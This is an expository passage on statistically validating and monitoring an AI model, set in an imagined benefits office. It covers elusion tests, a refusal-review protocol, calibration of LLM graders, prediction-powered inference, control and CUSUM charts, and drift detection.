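Each sample gives an estimate of how many documents in its pile are relevant. Suppose the party marked 10,000 documents as relevant, and the attorney agrees that 405 of the 500 sampled are relevant. The search found about 10,000 × 405 ÷ 500 = 8,100 relevant documents. If reviewers rejected 5,000 documents and 10 of the 500 sampled are relevant, they missed about 100. If the software excluded 90,000 and 20 of the 2,000 sampled are relevant, it missed about 900. Recall is then 8,100 ÷ (8,100 + 100 + 900), or about 89%.

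The order describes a recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review but sets no pass mark. A lower figure can be acceptable and a higher one inadequate, depending on what the search missed. The other side therefore receives the recall estimate, a table of all 3,000 verdicts and copies of the missed documents, except those that are legally privileged. If the discarded documents still include many important ones that don't duplicate others, the search continues and the party repeats the test as needed. A court-appointed expert, called a special master, settles any disagreement.

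This flexibility works because an opponent with every reason to complain examines the errors and a neutral person decides. The invented office has no opponent when it judges its own assistant, so a fixed pass mark is safer. The office could still get some outside scrutiny by showing anonymised errors to an organisation that represents claimants.

The order applies the same test to searches done entirely by people, using 2,500 documents from the rejected pile. Since the test needs only the discarded documents, it also works for a language model. Moghaddam and Alipour describe a review of research on opioid policy in which GPT-4 recommended excluding 41,742 of 43,480 articles. The validation study estimated a false-exclusion rate of zero, with an upper bound of 5%. That bound is reassuring if it means that GPT-4 wrongly excluded at most 5% of the relevant articles. But if it means that at most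 5% of the excluded articles were relevant, GPT-4 could have missed nearly 2,100, more than the 1,738 it kept. A protocol has to state which of these rates it uses.

The invented office needs an elusion test for its payment corrections. Suppose the assistant scans 60,000 payments a week and recommends 1,500 corrections, of which 1,470 are right. Experts check 600 of the 58,500 payments it left alone and find six that needed correcting, which suggests about 585 in total. By that estimate, the assistant found only about 72% of the payments that needed correcting, even though 98% of its recommendations were right. The estimate is rough because it is based on only six errors, and the true number of missed payments could be from about 200 to 1,300.

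### A protocol for the invented office's refusals

The office's protocol for refusals fits on one page.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use and class | High stakes. The assistant recommends refusing or stopping a benefit, and a caseworker decides after reading the file. Nobody may use its output to open a fraud inquiry. |
| System under test | The model version, prompt and document search listed in the appendix. Nobody changes them during the test. |
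| Inputs and subgroups | New claims and reviews of existing ones. Separate results for disabled claimants, people who used an interpreter, and files with missing documents. |
| Error | A recommendation to refuse or stop a benefit to which the person was entitled under the rules in force on the date of the claim. Experts report correct refusals with a wrong reason separately. |
| Test data | Every refusal recommendation from the Monday after approval until the sample is complete. The team that writes the prompt sees no results before then. |
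| Sample size | 1,050 |
| Pass mark | At most 2 confirmed errors, which puts the upper bound at 1% with 95% confidence. The error rate of caseworkers without the assistant must not be lower. |
| Reviewers | Four experts who decide such cases themselves and do not report to the project's manager. They record their own decision before they see the assistant's. Two experts score 100 of the cases independently, and a second expert confirms every error. A third settles disagreements. |
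| Deviations | The quality manager logs each one with a date and a reason. No case leaves the sample after an expert has opened it. Cases with no settled answer go on a list attached to the result. |
| Response to failure | At the third confirmed error, the assistant stops recommending refusals and caseworkers decide without it. The office corrects every wrong refusal. A new test requires a changed system and new cases, and its report lists all earlier attempts. |
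| New test | After any change to the model, prompt, document search or benefit rules, and before any new use. |
| Approval | The lead expert, the head of benefits and the head of appeals sign before the first case arrives. |

The sample is larger than the 628 in the earlier table because 628 is enough only if experts recognise every error. The office first planted 100 errors in old files, and its experts caught 60. Dividing 628 by 0.6 gives 1,047, which the office rounded up to 1,050. At 200 recommendations a week and half an hour per file, the test takes just over five weeks and 525 hours of expert time, plus 50 hours for the double scoring.

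Testing a bad system would take much less of that time. If 2% of the recommendations are wrong and experts catch 60% of these errors, they should find the third after about 250 files, early in the second week. The office can stop there because the remaining files could not change the result.

Validation is weakest for subgroups. If 105 of the 1,050 files concern disabled claimants and the experts find no errors among them, the office can rule out only error rates above roughly 5% for that group. Collecting enough files to rule out rates above 1% could take most of a year. The protocol should state this limit and have an expert keep reading every refusal for that group, even if the office later reduces checks for others.

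### When protocols become paperwork

Critics of protocols object that organisations can complete one without learning whether the system works. The manufacturer that received the FDA's warning letter is an extreme case. According to National Law Review, it allegedly told inspectors that it had used AI to create specifications, procedures and production records to comply with the FDA's requirements. The FDA found that the firm had failed to review these documents for accuracy. Even the more serious quality reviews at the Board of Veterans' Appeals produced a reassuring score without reducing the number of decisions that courts sent back.

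Regulators know this problem from outside AI too. Cuddy told O'Connell that difficulties can arise when companies treat the requirements for sterile medicines as "isolated checklist items" instead of parts of one system.

A case that Bhandari describes in Pharmaceutical Online supports both sides. A client had built an AI tool that rated the risk of incidents at its factories, and the quality team approved each rating, all of which looked reasonable. When Bhandari and the client compared several months of ratings by site, they found that the tool had never rated an incident at one site as high-risk. The tool had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. When the tool didn't find words such as "sterile", it rated incidents low or medium, including some that should have been high. The approvals were just paperwork, because the check they recorded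 could not have caught the fault. But a protocol that listed the sites as subgroups and required a test at each one would probably have exposed it before anyone relied on the tool. The client now requires a formal change and an assessment before using the tool at a site it hasn't been trained on.

Writing a protocol down can also expose mistakes directly, like the reversed thresholds in the EnterpriseVal pilot. These are single cases, so they can't show how often protocols improve decisions or whether the improvement is worth the hours spent writing them.

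An office can check whether its protocols have any effect. If no system has ever failed a test or received conditional approval, the pass marks may be too low or the reviewers too lenient. The office can also give a protocol to a team that didn't write it and ask them to rescore fifty old cases. If they have to ask what counts as an error, the protocol needs more work. Half a page is enough for draft letters, because a long protocol for low-stakes work uses up the patience that staff will need for higher-stakes work such as refusals.

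## Extending expert review with automated graders

The hypothetical benefits office needs more than 500 hours of expert time to test one version of the assistant on refusals. It must repeat the testing for each new version, perhaps with different experts. *EuroExec* (2026), which used human evaluators to judge language models on executives' decision tasks, lists this as a limitation of its method, because an organisation gradually loses access to the experts who set the original standard.

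An automated grader, often called an LLM judge, is a model that scores another model's outputs. It can score thousands of outputs in the time an expert needs to review a few files. It also makes mistakes, so the office has to measure how often it does so before relying on its scores.

### Setting up a grader

The office first turns the experts' scoring guide into instructions for the grader. Narrow questions are safer than broad ones because they leave less to judgement, so "Does this letter give the payment date that appears in the file?" is better than "Is this a good letter?" In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), GPT-5.1 graders answered narrow questions about other models' outputs, such as where a diagnosis appeared in a list. When a clinician checked the graders' answers, at least 95% of each grader's positive answers were right, and each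 grader found at least 96% of the cases it should have found.

Next, the experts and the grader independently score the same set of outputs, the calibration set. Suppose the office uses 300 payment corrections, including some known errors from earlier reviews so that there are enough wrong outputs to test the grader. The experts judge 60 to be wrong and 240 to be right. The grader flags 48 of the 60 wrong ones, a catch rate of 80%. It also flags 12 of the 240 right ones, a false-alarm rate of 5%, so its specificity (the share of right outputs it doesn't flag) is 95%.

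The grader scores outputs that no expert has read only after calibration. The calibration set should exclude cases that the office used while writing the grader's instructions, or the measured rates will probably be too good.

### Correcting the flagged rate

Suppose the grader flags 12% of 10,000 new outputs. That figure includes some right outputs and misses some wrong ones, so it needs the same correction as the expert reviewers' error counts did. If the true error rate is e, then

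flagged rate = e × catch rate + (1 − e) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for e gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (catch rate + specificity − 1)

which here is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.75, or about 9.3%. Of the 10,000 outputs, about 933 are wrong and the grader flags 747 of them. It also flags 453 of the 9,067 right ones, which brings the total to 1,200.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to automated graders and shows that the raw rate can be too high or too low. For the invented office's grader, the raw rate is too high when fewer than 20% of outputs are wrong, and too low when more are. If only 1% were wrong, the grader would still flag 5.75%, and about six in seven flags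 would be false alarms.

The corrected rate's margin of error comes from both the outputs that only the grader scored and the calibration set, which gives only estimates of the catch rate and specificity. In this example the 95% margin is about 3.7 percentage points either way, almost all of it from the calibration set. Grading 100,000 outputs instead of 10,000 would reduce it only to about 3.6 points.

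If the experts had scored 300 randomly chosen outputs without a grader, their margin would have been about 3.3 points, so adding the grader's 10,000 scores made the estimate slightly worse.

Lee and colleagues work out when this happens. Suppose a grader is equally good at recognising right and wrong outputs, and can score as many as the office likes. If half the outputs are wrong, the grader has to recognise about 85% of each kind before adding its scores to the experts' is better than using the expert scores alone. If 5% are wrong, it has to recognise about 96%, and if 1% are wrong, about 99%. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot answers, was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

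When errors are rare, most of the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, so the calibration set should contain more right outputs than wrong ones. With 150 of each, the office's margin would be about 4.4 points. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten of each and using the results to choose the mix for the rest.

A weak grader makes the correction unstable. The formula divides by catch rate + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags at random. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) reports that this divisor was only 0.09 when Mistral Large graded Gemma 3's biology answers. Dividing by 0.09 makes any error in the numerator about eleven times larger. On another model's answers to the same questions, the divisor was 0.38. Fiedler found that using one model's calibration for both can make the worse model appear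 better with high confidence. The invented office should therefore measure its grader again when it replaces the assistant, even if the grader stays the same.

### Adding expert scores to grader scores

Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the experts' scores by combining them with automated ones. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) explains that a large set of automated scores gives a more precise estimate than a small expert sample, but one that may be biased. The method uses the expert sample, which is unbiased, to estimate that bias and remove it.

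Suppose the grader finds errors in 6% of 10,000 outputs. On 300 of these, chosen at random, the experts find errors in 9% and the grader in 7%. The grader was two points too low on the outputs that both scored, so the office adds two points to its overall figure:

estimate = 6% + (9% − 7%) = 8%

Most of the margin of error comes from the gap between the experts' 9% and the grader's 7%, which was measured on only 300 outputs. The margin depends on how often the experts and the grader disagree about individual outputs. The experts found 27 errors and the grader flagged 21 outputs. If 18 of those flags were real errors, they disagree about twelve outputs, because the grader missed nine errors and raised three false alarms. The margin is then about 2.3 percentage points, compared with 3.2 for the experts alone. Without a grader, the experts would have to score more than 500 outputs to get the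 same margin.

But the same percentages could come from a much worse grader. If only 11 of its 21 flags were real errors, it would have missed 16 errors and raised ten false alarms. The estimate would still be 8%, but the margin would be about 3.4 points, so the office would do slightly better to ignore the grader. As a rough rule, a grader saves expert work only if it disagrees with the experts less often than they find errors. When 1% of refusals are wrong, it would have to disagree on fewer than one refusal in a hundred.

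A refinement called PPI++ reduces the weight of a poor grader:

estimate = expert rate + λ × (grader's rate on all outputs − grader's rate on the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the calculation above, and setting λ = 0 uses only the experts' reviews. The office chooses the λ that minimizes the margin. With the worse grader and λ = 0.5, the estimate is 8.5% and the margin is about 3.0 points, so even this grader helps a little. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ degraded less than the first correction as graders got worse.

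The first correction has an advantage when the error rate changes. It assumes that the grader's catch rate and specificity stay the same, whereas prediction-powered inference assumes that the gap between the experts' rate and the grader's rate stays the same. The grader with an 80% catch rate and 95% specificity was calibrated when 9.3% of outputs were wrong, and it flagged 12%, a gap of −2.7 points. If the true rate later rises to 30%, the grader flags 27.5%. Applying the old gap gives an estimate of 24.8%, while the first correction gives the correct 30%. An office that uses prediction-powered inference therefore needs fresh expert scores for each new estimate.

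Both methods are less reliable if the sample differs from the rest of the work. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that estimates can be biased when a grader is more accurate on some kinds of output than on others, so the office should calibrate letters and corrections separately. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most prediction-powered methods also assume that earlier scores don't affect which outputs the experts read next. Neither formula can correct the experts' mistakes. If the experts miss 40% of errors, the office will be correcting its grader to match those incomplete reviews.

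### How well graders agree with experts

An early test on specialist work gave modest results. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to choose the better of two answers to 25 questions in their field. GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60%, where guessing would give about 50%. The dietitians agreed with each other 75% of the time, and the psychologists 72%. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement by four percentage points in each field.

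More recent models do better, but unevenly. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) compared graders with physicians on five clinical tasks. On three tasks, the best of Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 agreed with physicians as often as physicians agreed with each other. On the other two it fell short, with 87% agreement against 92% between physicians on one and 84% against 95% on the other. No grader was best on every task. On a set of difficult diagnostic cases, Gemini agreed with physicians 68% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other, while Claude and GPT-5 did so 28% to 30% of the time. The graders' average scores for the same answers to those cases differed by up to 17 points. A grader's good result on one task is therefore weak evidence that it will do well on another, even when both involve medical reasoning.

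Training a smaller model on a few expert scores helped more reliably than rewriting its instructions. Buckley and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 2 to 46 cases per task, and its agreement with physicians rose by 4 to 15 points on all five tasks. Putting five scored examples in the prompt improved agreement on some tasks but reduced it on one from 76% to 67%. The trained model is small enough to run on a hospital's own hardware, which would also matter to a benefits office that can't send claimants' files to an outside supplier.

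*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used newer versions of GPT and Claude, and real questions from physicians. In their own specialties, 149 physicians compared answers from four systems, and GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 graded the same pairs. The graders generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best, but not about the order of the others. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking and −1 the reverse, Gemini averaged 0.47, Claude 0.27 and GPT-5.5 −0.20. Combining the graders gave −0.07, which was worse than using Gemini or Claude alone.

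These correlations are rough because there were only four systems to rank, so swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.67. The company behind the winning system, OpenEvidence, also supplied the questions and ran the surveys, though the physicians did not know which system had written which answer. The physicians agreed with each other only about three-quarters of the time, so no grader could have matched all of them.

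The type of task explains some of the variation. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covered 49 studies. Agreement ranged from 0.82 to 0.93 for structured documentation, but from 0.47 to 0.71 for complex reasoning, where physicians often disagreed with each other almost as much. The studies used different measures of agreement, so these ranges are only a rough guide. They suggest that the invented office could use a grader to check dates and amounts in letters well before it could use one to judge whether a refusal was right.

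### Shared errors, style and updates

A grader may miss an error because it would have made the same one. Li and colleagues argue that models from the same family share training data, and therefore gaps in knowledge. In 27 of the 49 studies, GPT models were the only graders. The review does not measure how often shared gaps hide errors, but a good average catch rate could conceal such gaps. Suppose ten of the 60 wrong corrections in the invented office's calibration set use an old savings limit, which changed last year, and the grader has the old limit too. It could miss all ten, catch 48 of the other 50, and still have a catch rate of 80%.

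The office would notice this if its experts knew the new limit and it reported the catch rate for each kind of error. It could also give the grader the current rules with each case, or choose a grader from a different model family. But 13 of the studies in the review had no human validators. When nobody who knows the subject has checked the outputs, two models may agree only because they share a mistake.

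Graders can also favour their own answers. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own in the study by Feng and colleagues, particularly on accuracy and clinical usefulness. Buckley and colleagues found no systematic self-preference in Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5. Since the results conflict, it seems prudent to exclude graders from the same supplier as the model being graded, as *DLawBench* (2026) does in its tests of legal advice.

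Style can also influence a score. Szymanski and colleagues found that GPT-4 often treated a more detailed answer as a clearer one, while the dietitians and psychologists wanted short answers that a client could follow. GPT-4 also overlooked harmful advice that the experts had noticed. But length can influence experts too. In the study by Feng and colleagues, physicians tended to rate every system as more accurate when its answer was the longer of the two.

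An office can test for some of these preferences before using a grader. Li and colleagues suggest checking that scores vary by less than 5% when the same content is presented in a different order and on a different scoring scale, and that the correlation between score and length is below 0.2. They call these limits starting points, not validated standards. Of the 49 studies, 36 reported no tests for bias.

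The grader may also change. Suppose an update lowers the specificity of the invented office's grader from 95% to 92%, while the assistant's true error rate stays at 9.3%. The grader now flags 14.7% of outputs, and the office, still using the old specificity in its formula, reports an error rate of 13%. A manager would probably look for a fault in the assistant. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) warned that scores for single answers are likely to shift more than comparisons between two answers when the grading model changes. None of the studies Li and colleagues reviewed tested whether a grader stayed stable over time. The office should fix the grader's version where the supplier allows it, and should rescore the calibration set with any new version before comparing its results with earlier ones.

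### MedJUDGE's three risk tiers

Li and colleagues propose a framework called MedJUDGE, which requires more evidence about a grader as the stakes rise. Some of its requirements are:

| | Tier A (low risk) | Tier B (moderate) | Tier C (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the grader's scores | Research and teaching | Support for care, with mandatory human verification | May directly inform decisions about a patient |
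| Choice of model | Preferably from a different family than the graded model | Test a different family | Test a panel from several families |
| Expert validation | A panel at one site | Specialists at several sites | Several institutions, with replication |
| Stability | Fix the version and record dates | Recalibrate every quarter | Monitor continuously, including with sentinel cases |

At Tiers B and C, an organisation must test a grader before using it for the biases that the framework considers critical, such as scoring equivalent cases differently because of a patient's race. The invented office's corrections would roughly fit Tier B and its refusals Tier C. The office could not meet the validation requirements alone, but it could share scored cases with other benefits offices.

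MedJUDGE is a proposal based on gaps in the literature, and nobody has shown that graders meeting it make fewer harmful mistakes. Only one of the 49 studies described a grader in production, and none involved a high-risk use. Feng and colleagues also got a poor result from combining three models, which makes MedJUDGE's preference for panels look less secure.

### Sending doubtful cases to people

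A grader does not have to score everything. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes a way to accept a grader's verdict only when it is confident enough, with a statistical guarantee about the accepted verdicts. Because a model's stated confidence tends to be too high, the method estimates confidence by prompting the model several times, each time with examples of a different person's judgements, and measuring how far the verdicts agree.

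The next step is to choose how confident the grader must be for its verdict to be accepted. Suppose the invented office wants the grader to disagree with its experts on at most 5% of accepted verdicts, and the grader and experts have both scored 500 corrections. The office starts with a strict threshold and gradually relaxes it, calculating a 90% confidence upper bound on the disagreement rate at each step.

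| Confidence required | Verdicts accepted | Disagreements | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 200 | 3 | 3.3% |
| 0.90 | 280 | 7 | 4.2% |
| 0.80 | 350 | 14 | 5.7% |

The office stops at 0.90 because at 0.80 the upper bound is over the limit, even though the observed rate is only 4%. When Jung and colleagues set thresholds for GPT-4 from observed rates alone, only about half of their repeated trials met the target. When they used the upper bound and a sequence of three models, about 91% did. That method accepted 56% of verdicts on summaries at a target of 90% agreement, and 63% of verdicts on chatbot answers at a target of 85%.

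Their system sends a doubtful case to a stronger model and gives no verdict if that model is also unsure. An office has to arrange the human review itself. If its grader leaves 300 of the week's 1,500 corrections undecided, experts need 50 hours a week to read them. They should review these corrections without seeing the grader's verdict, for the same reason that they decide a case before reading the assistant's recommendation.

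The guarantee covers the average rate of agreement with the human majority across accepted cases, so any particular verdict may still be wrong, and so may the majority. It assumes that new cases come from the same source as the calibration set. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation of this assumption by calibrating on some chatbots' answers and testing on others', and the guarantee still held in over 90% of trials. A change in the benefit rules could be a much larger shift. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026), which offers a similar guarantee, recommends recalibrating when the thresholds drift.

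*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) points out that the method was also designed for choosing between two answers. A verdict of "right" or "wrong" has two options as well, but the guarantee can mislead when errors are rare. If 2% of corrections are wrong, a grader that calls every correction right will agree with perfect experts 98% of the time, so it could meet a 95% guarantee without catching any errors.

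The invented office therefore needs a separate limit on errors among the corrections that the grader passes. Experts can check this limit with an elusion test on the passed corrections, and 299 checks without an error would again support a limit of 1%. For refusals, the grader should only add scrutiny. An expert reads every file and records a decision. If the grader has flagged a problem that she did not mention, a second expert looks at the file before the claimant loses any money.

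## Monitoring accuracy after deployment

Suppose the invented benefits office has started using its assistant for payment corrections, and about 2% of the recommendations are wrong. Each week experts check 200 of the 1,500 corrections, chosen at random. They find four errors in the first week, two in the second and seven in the third. Even if the error rate hasn't changed, a sample of 200 will contain seven or more errors about one week in nine, so the third week's result may be chance. The office needs a rule for when to investigate, because investigating every bad week would waste a lot of time and waiting for certainty could let thousands of claimants receive wrong payments.

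### Control charts

A control chart plots the result of each sample over time and marks a limit that results should rarely cross while the process is unchanged. Factories usually put the limit three standard deviations from the normal level. For an error rate p and a sample of n outputs, the upper limit is

p + 3 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With a usual error rate of 2% and 200 checks, the standard deviation is about one percentage point, and the limit, set three standard deviations above the usual rate, is 4.97%. Ten errors in 200 checks is 5%, so the office raises the alarm at ten errors.

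If the true error rate rises to 5%, each weekly sample has a 55% chance of containing at least ten errors, so the alarm comes after 1.8 weeks on average. With 50 checks a week, the limit is 7.9%, which takes four errors to exceed. At the same 5% error rate, a sample of 50 has only a 24% chance of containing that many, so the average wait is about four weeks.

The larger sample also causes fewer false alarms. While the error rate stays at 2%, the chart with 200 checks raises one every 134 weeks on average, and the chart with 50 checks raises one every 56 weeks. The office should calculate the false alarm rate from the binomial distribution, because counts of rare errors are lopsided. The usual figure for a limit of three standard deviations, one false alarm about every 740 weeks, is based on a bell curve.

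These figures assume that experts recognise every error. If they catch only 60%, a rise in the true error rate from 2% to 5% of corrections looks like a rise from 1.2% to 3%, and the average wait for an alarm with 200 checks a week grows from 1.8 weeks to 3.9. A falling catch rate can hide a rise completely. If the true rate goes from 2% to 3% while tired experts go from catching 60% of errors to catching 40%, they still find errors in 1.2% of corrections. The office therefore has to keep planting errors to test its experts for as long as it monitors the assistant.

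The chart also needs an accurate baseline error rate. If the true rate is 3%, a chart set for 2% will raise an alarm about every twelve weeks even though nothing has changed. One validation test rarely measures the rate precisely enough, so the office might treat the first two months of monitoring as provisional and then recalculate the limit. It must still compare the rate with the pass mark, because a chart set for 4% will rarely raise an alarm about a system that is consistently wrong 4% of the time, even if that rate is too high to pass.

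### CUSUM charts for small rises

A control chart judges each week separately, which makes it slow to detect small changes. With 200 checks a week, it takes twelve weeks on average to detect a rise from 2% to 3%. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence from successive weeks. The office can calculate it as

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + this week's errors − 5)

and raise the alarm when the total reaches 8. It subtracts five because that is halfway between the four errors it expects at a 2% error rate and the six it expects at 3%. In a normal week the total falls or stays at zero. If the experts find 6, 7, 5, 8 and 7 errors in five successive weeks, the total goes to 1, 3, 3, 6 and 8, and the office raises the alarm in the fifth week. On the ordinary chart, none of these weeks would have come close enough to the limit of ten to count.

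The table compares the average number of weeks before an alarm.

| True error rate | Control chart, 50 checks a week | Control chart, 200 checks a week | CUSUM, 200 checks a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (false alarms) | 56 | 134 | About 180 |
| 3% | 16 | 12 | 8 |
| 5% | 4.2 | 1.8 | 2.2 |

The CUSUM detects the small rise a month sooner than the ordinary chart and gives fewer false alarms, but it is slightly slower to detect the large rise. An office concerned about both can run the two charts on the same sample, though it would get somewhat more false alarms than with either chart alone.

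### Tests that allow a look at any time

Offices rarely wait for the weekly meeting to discuss errors. If an expert finds three on Monday morning, the manager will want to know right away whether three is a lot. An ordinary statistical test does not allow for unplanned or repeated checks, because its error probability applies to one look at a sample of a fixed size. If the office tests each week's sample at the 5% level, it has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if accuracy does not change.

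A sequential test limits the chance of a false alarm however often people check the results. In one simple version, the office gives the assistant a score that starts at 1. Each error multiplies the score by 2.5, because an error is 2.5 times as likely at a 5% error rate as at a 2% rate. Each correct output multiplies it by about 0.97 (0.95 ÷ 0.98). If the true error rate is 2% or lower, the score has at most a one in twenty chance of ever reaching 20. The office can therefore raise the alarm as soon as the score reaches 20.

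This helps most with sudden failures. Suppose a faulty update makes a fifth of the corrections wrong on the day the office starts a new test. The score reaches 20 after about 21 checks on average, while the experts would need about 50 checks to find the ten errors that trigger the weekly chart.

A long period with few errors lowers the score, which delays detection of a later rise. After ten weeks at a 2% error rate, the score is typically below one billionth, and a rise to 5% would then take more than eight weeks to detect. The office can restart the test every four weeks, but each restart carries a false alarm risk of up to 5%, which amounts to up to about one false alarm every eighteen months. A CUSUM does not build up this delay because its total cannot fall below zero.

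Running many charts at once causes false alarms too. If the office keeps a separate chart with 50 checks for each of three groups of claimants, it should expect a false alarm about every 19 weeks instead of every 56. But a single average can hide a serious decline in accuracy for one group. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) recommends sequential methods that limit the share of alarms that are false across all the charts.

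### Late, costly and missing reference answers

Every chart so far depends on experts who can promptly say which outputs were wrong. In its March 2026 report on the difficulties of monitoring AI systems, NIST lists the lack of good reference answers among the main obstacles to checking whether a system still works. It quotes Dolin and colleagues, who describe these answers after deployment as often "delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable".

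NIST held three workshops in April and May 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. It reports more than 250 participants, although the attendance figures it lists add up to 216. Two reviewers sorted participants' comments and passages from the papers into six categories of monitoring, and accuracy falls mainly under the first.

| Category | What it measures | What the invented office might check |
|---|---|---|
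| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | The error rate of payment corrections |
| Operational | Whether the service is consistent | How often the assistant fails to respond |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact, and the quality of the outputs | How often caseworkers open the file before accepting a recommendation |
| Security | Weaknesses to attack and misuse | Uploaded letters with hidden instructions for the assistant |
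| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws, standards and rules | Whether refusal letters explain the right to appeal |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | Whether eligible people have stopped applying |

Workshop participants also wanted thresholds that would trigger a review or correction, and asked whether anyone had measured a system's normal performance. Several mentioned the cost of monitoring, particularly when people have to check outputs or when an AI agent works on long tasks. Qualified staff were hard to hire. One participant proposed making monitoring "cheap enough to be practical", unless companies become willing to pay more for it.

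The report catalogues problems and opinions, so it does not establish how common each problem is or which monitoring method works best. Participants said that metrics differ so much between uses that standard tools are hard to build, so an office that buys a monitoring tool will still have to decide what to measure.

Dolin and colleagues propose a sequence of tests to make better use of scarce reference answers. An organisation first tests whether its data have changed since deployment. If they have, it tests whether accuracy has fallen by more than an amount it chose beforehand, then looks for the affected groups so that experts can concentrate on those cases. The proposal covers predictive models in medicine and excludes language models. The first test also needs reference answers, because one kind of change, described below, cannot be detected without them.

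### Signals that need no reference answers

Drift is a change over time in the inputs, or in the relation between inputs and right answers. Dolin and colleagues distinguish three kinds. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input does not, as when a factory closes and the invented office receives many claims from people with redundancy pay. In label shift, the mix of right answers changes, for example when a payroll fault doubles the number of payments that need correcting. In concept drift, the inputs look the same but the right answers change, as when the government lowers the savings limit for a benefit.

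An office can look for the first two without asking an expert by recording the type of claim, the length of the file and the number of missing documents, and comparing each week's figures with those from the validation test. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* applies control charts to medical images in this way. With 100 images a day, its method detected changes such as a switch from adults' chest X-rays to children's.

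A change in the system's confidence can also signal a change in accuracy. In the earlier example, experts found errors in 8% of the corrections that the assistant marked as doubtful and 0.5% of the rest, or 2% overall. If the doubtful share grows from 20% to 30% and the two error rates stay the same, the office should expect an overall rate of 0.3 × 8% + 0.7 × 0.5%, or 2.75%. This calculation takes seconds and covers every correction, but the estimate will be too low if the assistant starts making more mistakes in the corrections it doesn't mark as doubtful.

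The office can also run the assistant twice, or compare it with a second model. Where only one answer can be right, a disagreement means that at least one answer is wrong. In the literature-screening study described at the start, two runs of GPT-5.4 disagreed on 94 of 1,131 records, so they made at least 94 mistakes between them, an average error rate of at least about 4.2% per run. Disagreement doesn't give a maximum error rate, because two answers can share the same mistake.

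None of these signals detects concept drift. When the savings limit changes, the files look the same as they did the week before, and an assistant that still uses the old limit gives the same recommendations with the same confidence, so every signal stays flat while the error rate rises. But a benefits office usually knows when its rules will change, so it can have experts read a few hundred corrections in the first days under the new rules instead of waiting for a change to show up on a chart.

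### Whether these signals follow accuracy

Medical imaging offers some of the best evidence, because hospitals keep large collections of images with diagnoses. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived. A drift detector that used both the images and the outputs of a classifier for 14 conditions reacted to the first wave, with some delay. But the classifier's overall ability to tell patients with a condition from those without it hardly changed.

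The detector correctly reported that the patients had changed, but accuracy held up, so a hospital that used the detector to estimate accuracy would have wrongly concluded that it had fallen. Kore and colleagues see the result as a reason to monitor inputs as well as accuracy, which also seems right. A new disease may require a category that the classifier does not have, and an overall score for the existing categories may not reveal this.

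The detector's sensitivity also varied in ways the researchers could not explain. When they artificially changed the mix of patients, the detector flagged a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it missed increases in patients aged 65 and over until they reached 30%. Sensitivity depended heavily on sample size. With 4,000 images, the detector flagged a 40% increase in male patients, but with 500 it never did. A small office could wait months to collect enough cases, so monitoring without reference answers is not always faster.

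Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) tested the link between alarms and accuracy more directly in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*. They altered chest X-rays in thirty ways, such as blurring, rotating or darkening them, and gave them to two classifiers. One detector monitored the classifiers' internal representations, the numbers they compute from an image before reaching an answer. It raised the alarm in 97% of the tests, compared with 52% for a detector that monitored the outputs. The researchers then changed the internal numbers in six ways that left every output, and therefore every diagnosis, the same. The first detector raised the alarm all six times.

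Output probabilities were a better guide to harm, but only by some measures. The average change in the probabilities predicted increases in the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the true answer. Its prediction error was less than half that of always guessing the average increase. When Badea and colleagues instead measured how well the classifiers ranked patients with a condition above those without it, the same signal did 63% worse than guessing the average. It did 74% worse when they measured yes-or-no answers at a fixed cut-off. This last result is the most relevant to an office whose assistant advises a caseworker to correct a payment or leave it alone.

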